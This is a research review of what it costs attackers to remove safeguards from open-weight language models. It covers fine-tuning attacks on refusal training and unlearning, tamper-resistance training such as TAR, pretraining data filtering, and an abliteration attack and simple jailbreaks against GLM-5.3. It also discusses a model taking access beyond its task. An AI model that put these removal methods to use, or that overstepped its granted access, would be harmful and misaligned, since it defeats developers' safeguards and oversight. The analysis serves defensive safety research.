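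The ceiling is approximate. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn material less effectively after pretraining than during it, so an attacker might need several passes. A developer can also raise the ceiling by removing related science, but this deprives other users of useful knowledge. The argument gives no such ceiling for refusal training, because the model still has the knowledge and the attacker has no missing text to restore.

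The cost of a full retraining run is therefore most useful as a common baseline for research. For deciding whether to release a model, the effective barrier in dollars matters more. A removal cost of 1 percent of retraining could be as much protection as any safeguard can give, or much less, depending on the attacker's alternatives.

### Steps, tokens, FLOP and dollars

The choice of unit can change the cost comparison as much as the choice of denominator. The table below compares O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining with their longest fine-tuning attack. It shows the attack's length but not whether it succeeded.

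| Unit | Pretraining | Attack | Attack as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 131,130 | about 10,000 | 7.6% |
| Tokens | 550 billion | 305 million | 0.055% |
| GPU-hours | 15,632 | 34 | 0.2% |

The attack used a substantial fraction of the steps needed for retraining but a much smaller fraction of the tokens, because each attack step covered only about 33,000 tokens, compared with about 4.2 million for each pretraining step. The attack's share of GPU-hours is about four times its share of tokens because it did less useful computation per GPU-hour. The formula for compute assumes equal efficiency, so it can underestimate the GPU-hours needed for a small run.

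Comparisons between studies have the same problem. Shilov and colleagues' attack on the model trained without biology articles took 325 steps, and the attack in the table took about 31 times as many. But Shilov and colleagues used many more tokens per step, so the two attacks differ by less than a factor of two in tokens. The attack in the table used nearly 50 times as many FLOP, because the model was much bigger. Measured as a share of pretraining tokens, it was about one-eightieth the size.

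The ranking of two safeguards by difficulty of removal can depend on whether we count training steps, compute or total cost. Suppose an attacker can remove safeguard A from a model with 7 billion parameters in 5,000 steps, and safeguard B from a model with 70 billion parameters in 1,000 steps, with 33,000 tokens per step in both cases. Removing A takes five times as many steps and tokens, but training the larger model takes ten times as much compute per token, so the compute costs about $10 for A and $19 for B. If the attack on A also requires $20,000 worth of hazardous data and the attack on B doesn't, removing A becomes much more expensive than removing B.

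Some published figures measure lost capability rather than removal cost. Rathi and Radford compared filtering whole documents out of the training data with filtering out individual tokens. In their largest models, token filtering left medical performance at a level that an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. By this measure, token filtering looks more than 200 times as strong.

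Those factors measure how little the model knows at release. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to restore the medical ability, undoing token removal took only about nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. A model that had undergone unlearning started with a much worse score on medical text than the filtered models, but it needed the fewest tokens to recover. Poor performance at release is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will take a lot of training to remove.

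### Costs beyond compute

For some attacks, compute may be one of the smaller expenses. The 34 GPU-hours in the table would cost about $68 at $2 an hour. The attack used the WMDP collection of biology papers, and O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They suggest that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert input, and that genuinely dangerous material could be even harder to collect.

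The $200,000 also paid for tests and for topics that a particular attacker might not need, so it isn't an estimate of what an attacker would spend on data. Data is also easy to copy, so once someone shares a suitable dataset, the next attacker may get it for free. O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody knows much about how the effort put into a hazardous dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

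Much of the cost of removing a safeguard doesn't depend on how long the attacker trains the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code, hardware and expertise to run thousands. If data and labour cost $20,000 and computing costs $175, a better safeguard that makes the attacker train for ten times as long raises the computing cost to $1,750, but the total by only 8 percent. Making the data twice as expensive to obtain could add much more.

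The cost of expertise depends on the attacker. Tse and colleagues distinguish, in increasing order of capability, ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams that can do full fine-tuning, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. A professional team already has the engineers that other attackers would have to hire. The largest models are also hard to run, let alone fine-tune, without substantial hardware and expertise.

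Attackers also have to find settings that work. Rathi and Radford tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each change to the weights, and used the one that restored the medical ability in the fewest steps. Counting only the tokens in the best run leaves out those used in the other runs. In the 70-billion-parameter example, 50 full trials at $175 each would cost $8,750, or 0.1 percent of the cost of retraining. Likewise, if an attack costs $175 and works one time in ten, an attacker who keeps trying until it works will spend $1,750 on average. Published results can spare later attackers much of the search for settings.

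An attack can also damage the model's general ability. A model that answers hazardous questions correctly but can no longer follow a conversation may be little use to the attacker. Rosati and colleagues therefore let the definition exclude attacks that reduce the model's other abilities by more than a set amount. Making this limit stricter may raise the removal cost and never lowers it.

Attackers may be able to limit the damage to a model's other abilities by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, but this takes more compute. In Shilov and colleagues' attack, half of the tokens were ordinary text, so the attack took twice as much compute as the biology text alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that mixing in Wikipedia text didn't improve their attacks. An attacker who only wants answers to a few narrow questions can tolerate a model that has become worse at everything else, but not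 one who wants it to plan and carry out a long project.

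## The cost of undoing safeguards added after pretraining

Refusal training and unlearning leave most of what a model learned in pretraining in its weights. Removing either safeguard tends to take little data and compute because it mainly restores access to abilities the model still has.

A model can score low on a test of hazardous knowledge even when its safeguard is easy to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* tests a simple unlearning method that trains a model until its activations on hazardous biology text resemble random noise. The method cut the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70.5 to 27.3 percent, close to the score for guessing. Short fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy back to 61.6 percent on average.

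Some developers have responded by simulating the attack during training and looking for weights from which it fails.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson and colleagues called their version meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. It runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop simulates the attacker, and the outer loop changes the model to make the attack less successful. Each round has four steps:

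1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the harmful task for K steps, keeping the weights from every step.
2. Measure the error of each of these K copies on the harmful task.
3. Measure the original model's error on the task it is supposed to do.
4. Adjust the original weights slightly to reduce the total error below.

total error = desired-task error − average harmful-task error of the K copies

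The minus sign makes the total fall when the attacked copies do badly. The desired-task error keeps the training from simply wrecking the model. MLAC also trains the simulated attacker's learning rate and final layer to make the attack as strong as possible.

When a task has only two possible answers, a model can get a very large error by always choosing the wrong one, but an attacker could then recover the right answers by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore measures the error only after letting the simulated attacker correct for swapped labels.

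The experiment on professions and gender, in which 16 simulated steps were enough to block a real attacker, used 50,000 rounds of this training on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. With no simulated steps and no label correction, MLAC becomes an older method that removes gender information from the activations but does not account for changes to the weights. That method had no visible effect on what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning. Evidently, it is much easier to hide information from someone who only reads the activations than from someone who can train the model.

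*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards* applied the same idea to models with 8 billion parameters. Its method, TAR, starts from a model already treated with the noise-based unlearning and then simulates attacks of up to 64 steps. Tracing how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computing at this size. As an approximation, TAR works out which change to the attacked weights would hinder the attacker and applies it to the original ones. It also saves computing by treating points along a single attack as separate attacks of different lengths.

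The other main difference is in what counts as a failed attack. When the researchers tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, as MLAC does, the error shot up in the first few steps and then quickly fell again. TAR instead aims for high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its probability almost evenly over all possible next tokens. This eventually kept the attacker's error high throughout the simulated attack. The quantity TAR minimises is:

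total error = λ₁ × tamper-resistance error after the attack + λ₂ × retain error

For biology, the tamper-resistance error is the negative of the entropy. The retain error combines the model's error on ordinary text with the squared distance between its new and old activations on that text. The researchers set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1.

### What TAR withstood

The researchers attacked a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model protected with TAR in 26 ways, varying the learning rate, training algorithm, data, batch size and share of weights trained. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as those simulated during TAR's training. After the attacks, the model averaged 35.2 percent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 70.5 percent for an undefended model. Models protected with four other unlearning methods averaged between 61.3 and 66.0 percent. The TAR model's averages after attack were even lower on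 the benchmark's chemistry and cybersecurity questions, at 27.1 and 28.6 percent.

This protection reduced the model's general ability. Its score on MMLU, excluding subjects related to biosecurity, fell from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. Setting λ₁ to 1 instead of 4 kept that score at 62.5 percent, but the model's score on hazardous knowledge after attack rose to 39.9 percent.

Where TAR did resist attack, the attacked models also did badly on ordinary questions. An attacker who needs a generally capable model would have to do more work to repair it. But an honest user could do the same damage by accident if hazardous biology got into their fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on unrelated material worked well. Training on economics texts raised the economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while the score on hazardous knowledge rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent.

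The researchers acknowledge that the protection was uneven against attacks that train only a small set of added weights and against attacks with some learning rates unlike the simulated ones. An earlier version also failed against a two-stage attack, which brought the hazardous score to 58.7 percent. Adding a 64-step version of that attack to the simulations cut the score to 29.7 percent.

The researchers present this as evidence that developers can patch specific weaknesses. Developers can do so only before release, and an attacker can then look for an attack that the developer never simulated.

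The first version of the TAR paper reported that TAR withstood attacks of 1,000 steps, but Qi and other outside researchers found that this result depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. The TAR team confirmed this and traced its original result to a software fault that replaced the team's chosen random seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks used only example orders already used in TAR's training. With the fault fixed, the protection was consistent for 500 steps and unpredictable after that.

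### What other researchers found

Casper and colleagues report that even the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps in outside tests. Rosati and colleagues found even less resistance in February 2026. They attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different safeguards, using five learning rates, and counted the steps until the model scored above 60 percent on WMDP-Bio. The table shows averages over three runs for some of the methods. ELM and RMU are unlearning methods, and GradDiff raises the model's error on hazardous text while trying to preserve its performance on other text.

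| Safeguard | Score at start | Steps at rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached in 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | not reached in 510 | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached in 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, the model protected by TAR scored only 30.7 percent after 510 steps. But attackers choose their own learning rate, so the relevant figure is the 66 steps TAR lasted at the rate that worked best for them. GradDiff, a much simpler method, lasted about as long, although its results at one rate varied enormously between runs.

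The unprotected model is a useful comparison because it also needed some training to reach 60 percent. At the four higher learning rates, TAR made the attack take about three to seven times as many steps. ELM at most doubled the number. The ELM model started 28 points behind the unprotected one but needed no more than about ten extra steps, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Some of the gain may have come from relearning how to answer multiple-choice questions, since the ELM model started below chance.

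These results don't directly contradict the 500 steps in the TAR paper. Rosati and colleagues attacked a slightly newer Llama model, and the two papers probably scored the test differently, because their unprotected models started at 48 and 70 percent. Rosati and colleagues were also comparing earlier defences with their own method. Still, TAR's developers had themselves reported trouble with unfamiliar learning rates, and a competent attacker would try a range of learning rates early on. Rosati and colleagues also found the earlier defences very easy to undo with training algorithms that adjust for how sharply the error curves.

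The disagreement makes little difference in dollars. If each step covers 33,000 tokens, then at the earlier prices, 66 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters would cost about 15 cents in computing, and 500 steps would cost about $1. The safeguard would have to withstand about 4.5 million steps for its removal to cost 1 percent as much as pretraining such a model on 15 trillion tokens.

In the TAR experiments, protection lasted longer as the simulated attacks grew from 8 steps to 64, but the developer needs compute to run the simulations. TAR made 750 updates to the model, with one 64-step attack per update, so it simulated 48,000 attack steps to get reliable protection against about 500. The developer runs the simulations only once, while every attacker who starts from the released weights has to run an attack. Even so, these results don't suggest that the method could be extended from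 hundreds of steps to millions.

Data adds to these costs. At 33,000 tokens per step, 126 steps would use about 4 million tokens, roughly the length of 400 scientific papers. An attacker reversing unlearning needs some relevant text, but far less than teaching the subject from scratch would require.

### The price of removing refusals

TAR protected refusals much less than it protected knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR applied to its refusal training complied with 63.9 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary version. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The comparison with biology isn't entirely fair, since the refusal version was trained with only 100 updates and a much smaller weight on tamper resistance.

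Fine-tuning can quickly undo ordinary refusal training. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model with no added defence on a dataset of harmful conversations. It passed their threshold for harmful answers in 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. They report that TAR and another defence, RepNoise, also failed to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

These are small models, but a cost figure is also available for GLM-5.3, a frontier model. Z.AI launched it in August 2026 and released the weights two weeks later. According to a news report by Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights.

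*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the simulated tests.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers removed a model's refusals through abliteration, an attack that edits the weights directly to suppress refusal behaviour. This took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. Refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from over 90 percent to between 2 and 12 percent, and the model did no worse on science questions.

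The successful attack cost $4,400. The widely repeated figure of $1,200 is Anthropic's estimate for a team that has done this before, which would need about 600 GPU-hours. Both figures work out at $2 per GPU-hour, so they appear to cover only chip rental, not salaries. The difference between them suggests that most of the computing in the first attempt was used to work out how to do it.

The price of removal is tiny beside the cost of pretraining. Z.AI's earlier model GLM-5 gives an idea of the scale. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* reports that it uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token and that Z.AI trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens:

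6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion = 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Under the same chip assumptions as before, that is about 4.75 million GPU-hours, or $9.5 million. If GLM-5.3 cost about as much to pretrain, Anthropic's attack cost 0.05 percent of that, and an experienced team's would cost an estimated 0.01 percent.

The same example shows that counting training steps can badly underestimate the cost for a very large model. By the usual formula, 300 steps of fine-tuning on 40 billion active parameters would cost about $3. Testing the edited model and trying different edits could easily account for much of the difference, though Vonk doesn't break down the hours and Anthropic's method was not ordinary fine-tuning. All 744 billion parameters also have to fit in the chips' memory, even though the model uses only a fraction of them at a time.

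Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost far more than removing Llama 2-Chat's, which cost less than $200 in computing. But a model the size of GLM-5 has more than ten times as many parameters as Llama 2-Chat, so the higher cost is weak evidence that refusals have become harder to remove.

Many attackers would not need to spend even $1,200. In Anthropic's tests, with 50 trials of each method, GLM-5.3 complied 64 percent of the time when given a false cover story and 92 percent of the time when given the beginning of its own reasoning. Editing the weights raised compliance to 100 percent. The first two methods don't count as tampering and cost almost nothing, so it is hard to treat $1,200 as the cost of getting past this safeguard. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Users can't edit those models' weights, and Anthropic's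 interface doesn't let them supply the model's reasoning.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk points out that the analysis suits the company's commercial interests. But others could test the central claim once the weights were public, and modified versions of the model appeared online within days.

### Restraint in a model's goals

Training a model to keep its goals limited is a safeguard on behaviour, like refusal training, so an attacker doesn't need to teach the model any missing knowledge to undo it. If this restraint is as easy to remove as refusal training, removing it from a frontier-scale model might cost thousands of dollars, not millions. The results for TAR also suggest that such restraint would be hard to protect, since TAR protected knowledge much better than refusals.

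Restraint could be harder to remove than refusal. Refusal is often a single decision at the start of an answer, and Anthropic's edit worked because that behaviour could be found in the weights. Restraint involves many decisions over a long task, such as whether to use a password the model has found or whether to keep working after the job is done. It may not have a single source that an attacker can edit. Removing it by fine-tuning might then require records of long tasks, which are more expensive to produce than short harmful answers.

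The computing would probably still be cheap. Ten thousand records of 30,000 tokens each total 300 million tokens. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on them once would cost about $100 by the formula, or perhaps many times that in practice. Producing the records and checking that the attack had worked would probably cost more than the training.

Restraint is also difficult to protect with a method like TAR. Texts on hazardous biology differ from texts on economics, so a developer can make training on the first fail while training on the second still works. Goals are much harder to separate this way. A company that fine-tunes a model to be more persistent at ordinary office work is training the same planning skills that an attacker would use. Blocking that training would make the model less useful to honest customers, but if the developer allows it, a customer might unintentionally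 weaken the restraint just by fine-tuning the model for ordinary work.

The experiments described here don't settle how much it would cost to remove a model's restraint. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards* and Rosati and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge and harmful answers, while Anthropic measured refusals and compliance with harmful assignments. A model could start taking access it hadn't been given and still get the same scores on all of these tests. To measure the cost of removing restraint, researchers would have to give models limited tasks before and after tampering and record how often the models went beyond what the task required.

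A restraint that keeps a model from doing more than it is told would do little against deliberate misuse, even if it were expensive to remove. An attacker can leave it in place and remove only the refusals, and the model will then carry out harmful tasks as instructed.

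## The cost of teaching back knowledge left out of pretraining

Pretraining filtering keeps hazardous material out of the training data, so a short attack should have no hidden knowledge in the weights to restore. An attacker has to obtain the missing material and teach it to the model. Most experiments support this reasoning, but filtering's measured advantage over unlearning ranges from about 1.5-fold to more than tenfold. The attacks are still cheap, with the longest costing about $68 in computing.

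### Why missing knowledge should cost more

Suppose a field consists of 1,000 facts and an attacker has text covering 50 of them. If the model learned all 1,000 in pretraining and unlearning only suppressed them, training on that text may bring back the other 950 as well. If the model never saw any of them, training on that text teaches it the 50 and whatever it can infer from them. The attacker needs more text and a longer training run to teach it the rest.

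O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models lacked knowledge of hazardous biology or were only suppressing it, by fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject. Some of the models had been pretrained on filtered data. Others had been pretrained on unfiltered data and then put through circuit breaking, which trains a model until its activations on hazardous text point in a different direction from the original ones. The fine-tuning quickly undid the circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Unrelated text can't teach a model virology, so the models with circuit breaking must still have had the knowledge.

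However, a model that wasn't trained on a subject may already have most of what it needs to learn it. In their paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny to sort news articles by topic, then used unlearning to remove its ability to tell world news from business news. The unlearned model needed 252 training steps on average to recover. A copy that had never been trained to sort the articles learned the distinction in 75 steps, while a model with random weights failed to learn it in 1,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the untrained copy was also much worse at the other topics. But it shows that missing abilities can take fewer training steps to restore than suppressed ones. A model that can already read English needs few new facts to tell world news from business news.

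The argument for filtering pretraining data is strongest when a capability depends on many specific facts that the model can't work out from the rest of its training, as hazardous biology probably does.

### Ten thousand steps of hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, pick out technical terms from 15,231 of the papers behind WMDP-Bio. They kept 6,178 terms that were characteristic of those papers and not of biology in general. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98 percent of the hazardous ones, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The researchers deliberately erred toward removing too much. The gentler filter also used a classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

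The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. It used 18 percent as many GPU-hours as one pretraining run but less than 1 percent as many FLOP, presumably because the GPUs sit idle while the keyword search runs on CPUs. A developer has to filter each dataset only once, however many models it trains on it.

The filtered models started the attack with this handicap:

| Model | Stricter multiple-choice test | Test without visible options | Average on general tests |
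|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Gentler filter in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25 percent on both biology tests. The unfiltered model scored not far above that, because the researchers stopped training it once it passed 50 percent on the original, easier version of WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size but had far more training, scores 64.6 percent on the stricter multiple-choice test. An attacker who matched the unfiltered model would therefore regain only 8 to 12 points and still have a model with little knowledge of hazardous biology.

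The researchers attacked the filtered models by training them for two passes over 24,453 of the WMDP biology papers. In two runs they changed every weight, and in two they trained only a small set of added weights. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs and cost the $68 calculated earlier, which is 0.2 percent of the cost of pretraining. It used 0.055 percent as many tokens as pretraining.

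O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted for the whole run, so the attack had not fully succeeded when it stopped. The $68 figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the removal cost. The attack didn't show that removal is possible for $68, and a better attack might succeed for less. The researchers think it likely that other attacks would get more out of their models.

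The most lenient filter they built removed 0.94 percent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 2.02 percent in the last phase. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 5.7 billion tokens, 19 times as many as the attack used. As a rough estimate, an attacker who had all that text could train the model on it once, at the attack's speed, for about $1,300, or roughly 4 percent of the cost of pretraining.

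The filtered model resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. The researchers still ask whether this is enough, calling it "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing, which seems right for a model of this size. If data and labour cost $20,000, as assumed earlier, computing would be only about 6 percent of the total cost even for the attack that uses $1,300 of it.

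### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that accepts or rejects whole files lets through hazardous passages in otherwise harmless documents, and models can learn a surprising amount from such passages. OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English web pages, learned basic French from the occasional French sentence in them. Rathi and Radford found that medical text is just as scattered, with only about 23 percent of their training documents containing no medical tokens. In the documents that a classifier marked as medical, only about half of the tokens were medical, so removing those documents also discarded a lot of harmless text.

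They therefore filtered individual tokens. A small classifier marks each medical token in the training data. Removal, the strongest version of the method, replaces each marked token with a placeholder that the model never has to predict. Loss masking, a milder version, lets the model see the medical tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them.

At 1.8 billion parameters, removal caused the setback mentioned earlier, equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in training compute. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Removal made the models slightly worse at biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

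Recovery took nothing like 7,000 times as long, because the attacker's model could already read, write and follow an argument. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. They compared the filtered models with one that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method:

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
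|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 |

The 13-fold advantage is large, but document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, was barely harder to undo than unlearning in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured recovery. O'Brien's team asked questions about biology, while Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts the next token in a medical paper. A model can improve at the second task by learning how medical papers are written, without learning much medicine.

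As models grew, recovering the knowledge took a smaller share of pretraining compute for every safeguard, including filtering. The share fell fastest for unlearning, so filtering's lead over unlearning widened.

In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40 percent of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. A developer who wants this protection therefore has to decide on it before spending most of the training budget, because adding it to a nearly finished model would be expensive.

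Every filter makes mistakes, and a capable model may learn from the few hazardous passages that slip through. To address this, Shilov and colleagues, whose experiment with Wikipedia's biology articles came up earlier, designed selective gradient masking (SGTM). It leaves the biology in the training data but reserves a small part of the network for it. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change, and the developer deletes what they have learned before releasing the model. The researchers hope that unlabelled biology will also end up mostly in the reserved weights, since the model already handles the subject there. This approach is called knowledge localization, and its main attraction is that it tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. In their tests, undoing SGTM took seven times as many steps as undoing RMU.

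### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering can at best leave a model ignorant, and some researchers have tried to make models harder to teach than an ignorant one. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with false details, then added the results to the last phase of pretraining. This didn't help on most tests, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

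Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with direct suppression. They used medicine as the stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Their method works as follows:

1. A classifier ranks the training documents by medical content, and the developer removes the most medical ones, up to 20 percent of all tokens.
2. The model trains normally on the remaining 80 percent.
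3. After every 50 normal steps, it takes one suppression step on the most medical of the removed documents. This step shifts the weights in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting the text.

The suppression step is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training with the sign reversed. It tends to damage general abilities when applied to a finished model. Here, the normal training steps between suppression steps keep repairing the damage to everything except medicine, which is now rare in the ordinary data. If the batches are the same size, one extra step in 50 adds about 2 percent to the compute.

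Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers from the PubMed database until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The last column shows the number of tokens needed to undo DETER divided by the number of pretraining tokens, which was 20 per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens to undo filtering alone | Tokens to undo DETER | Ratio | DETER tokens as a share of pretraining |
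|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 | 0.010% |

The ratio in the fourth column grows quickly with model size, which is the paper's most encouraging result, but the share in the last column doesn't grow. The largest model was pretrained on about 20.6 billion tokens, and undoing DETER took 2.09 million, or 0.010 percent of that. Undoing filtering alone took 0.0005 percent. DETER's advantage over filtering grows with size partly because undoing filtering takes a smaller share of pretraining in larger models. At the prices used earlier, the attack on the largest DETER model would cost about 2 cents in computing.

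At 10,000 tokens per paper, 0.10 million tokens is about ten papers. That is too few to teach a small language model medicine, so much of the recovery must have been in style and vocabulary. When the researchers extended the attack on the two largest models to 0.08 percent of the pretraining tokens, the DETER models were still worse at medical questions than models with document filtering alone, but no longer worse than models with token filtering. DETER's lasting advantage over the best existing filter may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

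Token filtering was less effective here than in Rathi and Radford's experiment. In models of about 1 billion parameters, undoing it took 2.2 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering, while Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of almost nine at 1.8 billion. The two teams used different classifiers and removed different amounts of text, and model size may also matter, so neither ratio is a safe guide to what another developer would get.

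DETER's side effects were modest. The largest DETER model predicted ordinary text almost as well as an unfiltered model, and its performance on biology questions dropped less than the token-filtered model's. Starting the suppression later in pretraining made the medical knowledge harder to restore but hurt biology performance more.

Training algorithms keep running averages of past updates, and DETER normally keeps separate averages for normal and suppression steps. In one failed variant, the two shared their averages. The resulting models scored far worse on medicine before the attack, but nearly all of the difference disappeared within the attack's first few steps. In the larger of the two model sizes tested, the shared version was also easier to undo. As with unlearning, a very poor score at release did not show that the safeguard would last.

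Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and tested a single subject. They haven't yet combined suppression with token filtering or compared it with TAR or SGTM. They acknowledge that the attack budgets are small in absolute terms and that every method failed within them.

### Does ignorance explain the resistance?

All of these comparisons assume that filtered models are slow to recover because they lack knowledge. Rosati and colleagues challenged this with the rescaling experiment described earlier, which changed how fast the models from O'Brien's team learned but not their outputs. They trained the models on 1,172 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio and tested them on 100 others. The table shows the accuracy after 293 updates, averaged over three runs:

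| Model | On the training questions | On new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling erased the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models on the training questions. Slowing the unfiltered model put it slightly behind the original filtered model on new questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien's team measured is an artifact of how the weights were scaled, and that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker accounts for this.

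The experiment shows that a gap in training speed doesn't prove that knowledge is missing, but the broader conclusion goes further than the data. On new questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the faster filtered model still finished 6 points behind the unfiltered one. With 100 questions and three runs, that difference could be noise, but if a larger test showed no difference, that could be noise too. The researchers also didn't try the helpful rescaling on the unfiltered model. If it had sped up that model as well, the original gap might have reappeared. The relevant comparison is between the fastest versions of the two models, because an attacker would choose those.

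The attack also differed greatly from the one it was meant to reinterpret. It lasted 293 updates instead of about 10,000 and used only plain gradient descent at one learning rate. The mathematics behind the rescaling is exact for that algorithm, but the researchers note that other algorithms need their own analysis. The attack also trained on test questions instead of scientific papers. The filtered model scored about as well on new questions as always choosing the longest answer does on the full test, so some of what the models learned may have been how to take the test.

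In a narrower passage, Rosati and colleagues limit their finding to these runs and this budget, and they accept that filtering can still slow an attack. Their theorems address a different question, showing that the absence of information can't guarantee resistance. Rescaling can't supply a fact the model has never seen. It lowers the cost of training, which was already the cheapest part of the attack, but the attacker still needs the same data.

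### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not have to train the model at all, because the missing information can be put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous biology papers and had an AI model write a question about each one that a non-expert would find hard to answer without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because they could still read and use facts that had been filtered out of their training data.

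Giving the model a page that contains the missing knowledge isn't tampering under the definition used here, since the weights stay the same, and it takes only the effort of finding the right page. The researchers reply that someone who can find the page can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a project that draws on hundreds of papers, where the attacker wants the model to do the searching and reading.

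How well a model can use such material probably depends on how much related knowledge it has. Rathi and Radford's filtered models repeated medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. Those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that larger ones may be able to learn a hazardous subject from a few examples in the prompt.

Circuit breaking helps here because it interferes with the processing of hazardous text from any source, including the prompt. In O'Brien's tests, models with both filtering and circuit breaking failed to answer even when the prompt contained the abstract. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract, probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the abstract supplies what the filter removed. Adding an easily removed safeguard to one that is hard to remove does little to raise the removal cost if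 the attacker can get around the harder one.

### Abilities that filtering can't isolate

Some unwanted behaviour doesn't depend on special knowledge. A model needs precise facts to explain how a virus spreads between mammals, but it can be abusive or comply with harmful requests without them. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which had been trained without toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 example answers to harmful requests, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. Before any fine-tuning, it was easier than the unfiltered model to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples.

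Hacking is a harder case because it does take knowledge, but much of that knowledge is ordinary programming. Someone who can find and fix a memory error in a program has much of the skill needed to exploit one. A filter that removed everything useful to a hacker would also remove much of what makes a model good at writing software, which is one of the main reasons people use these models.

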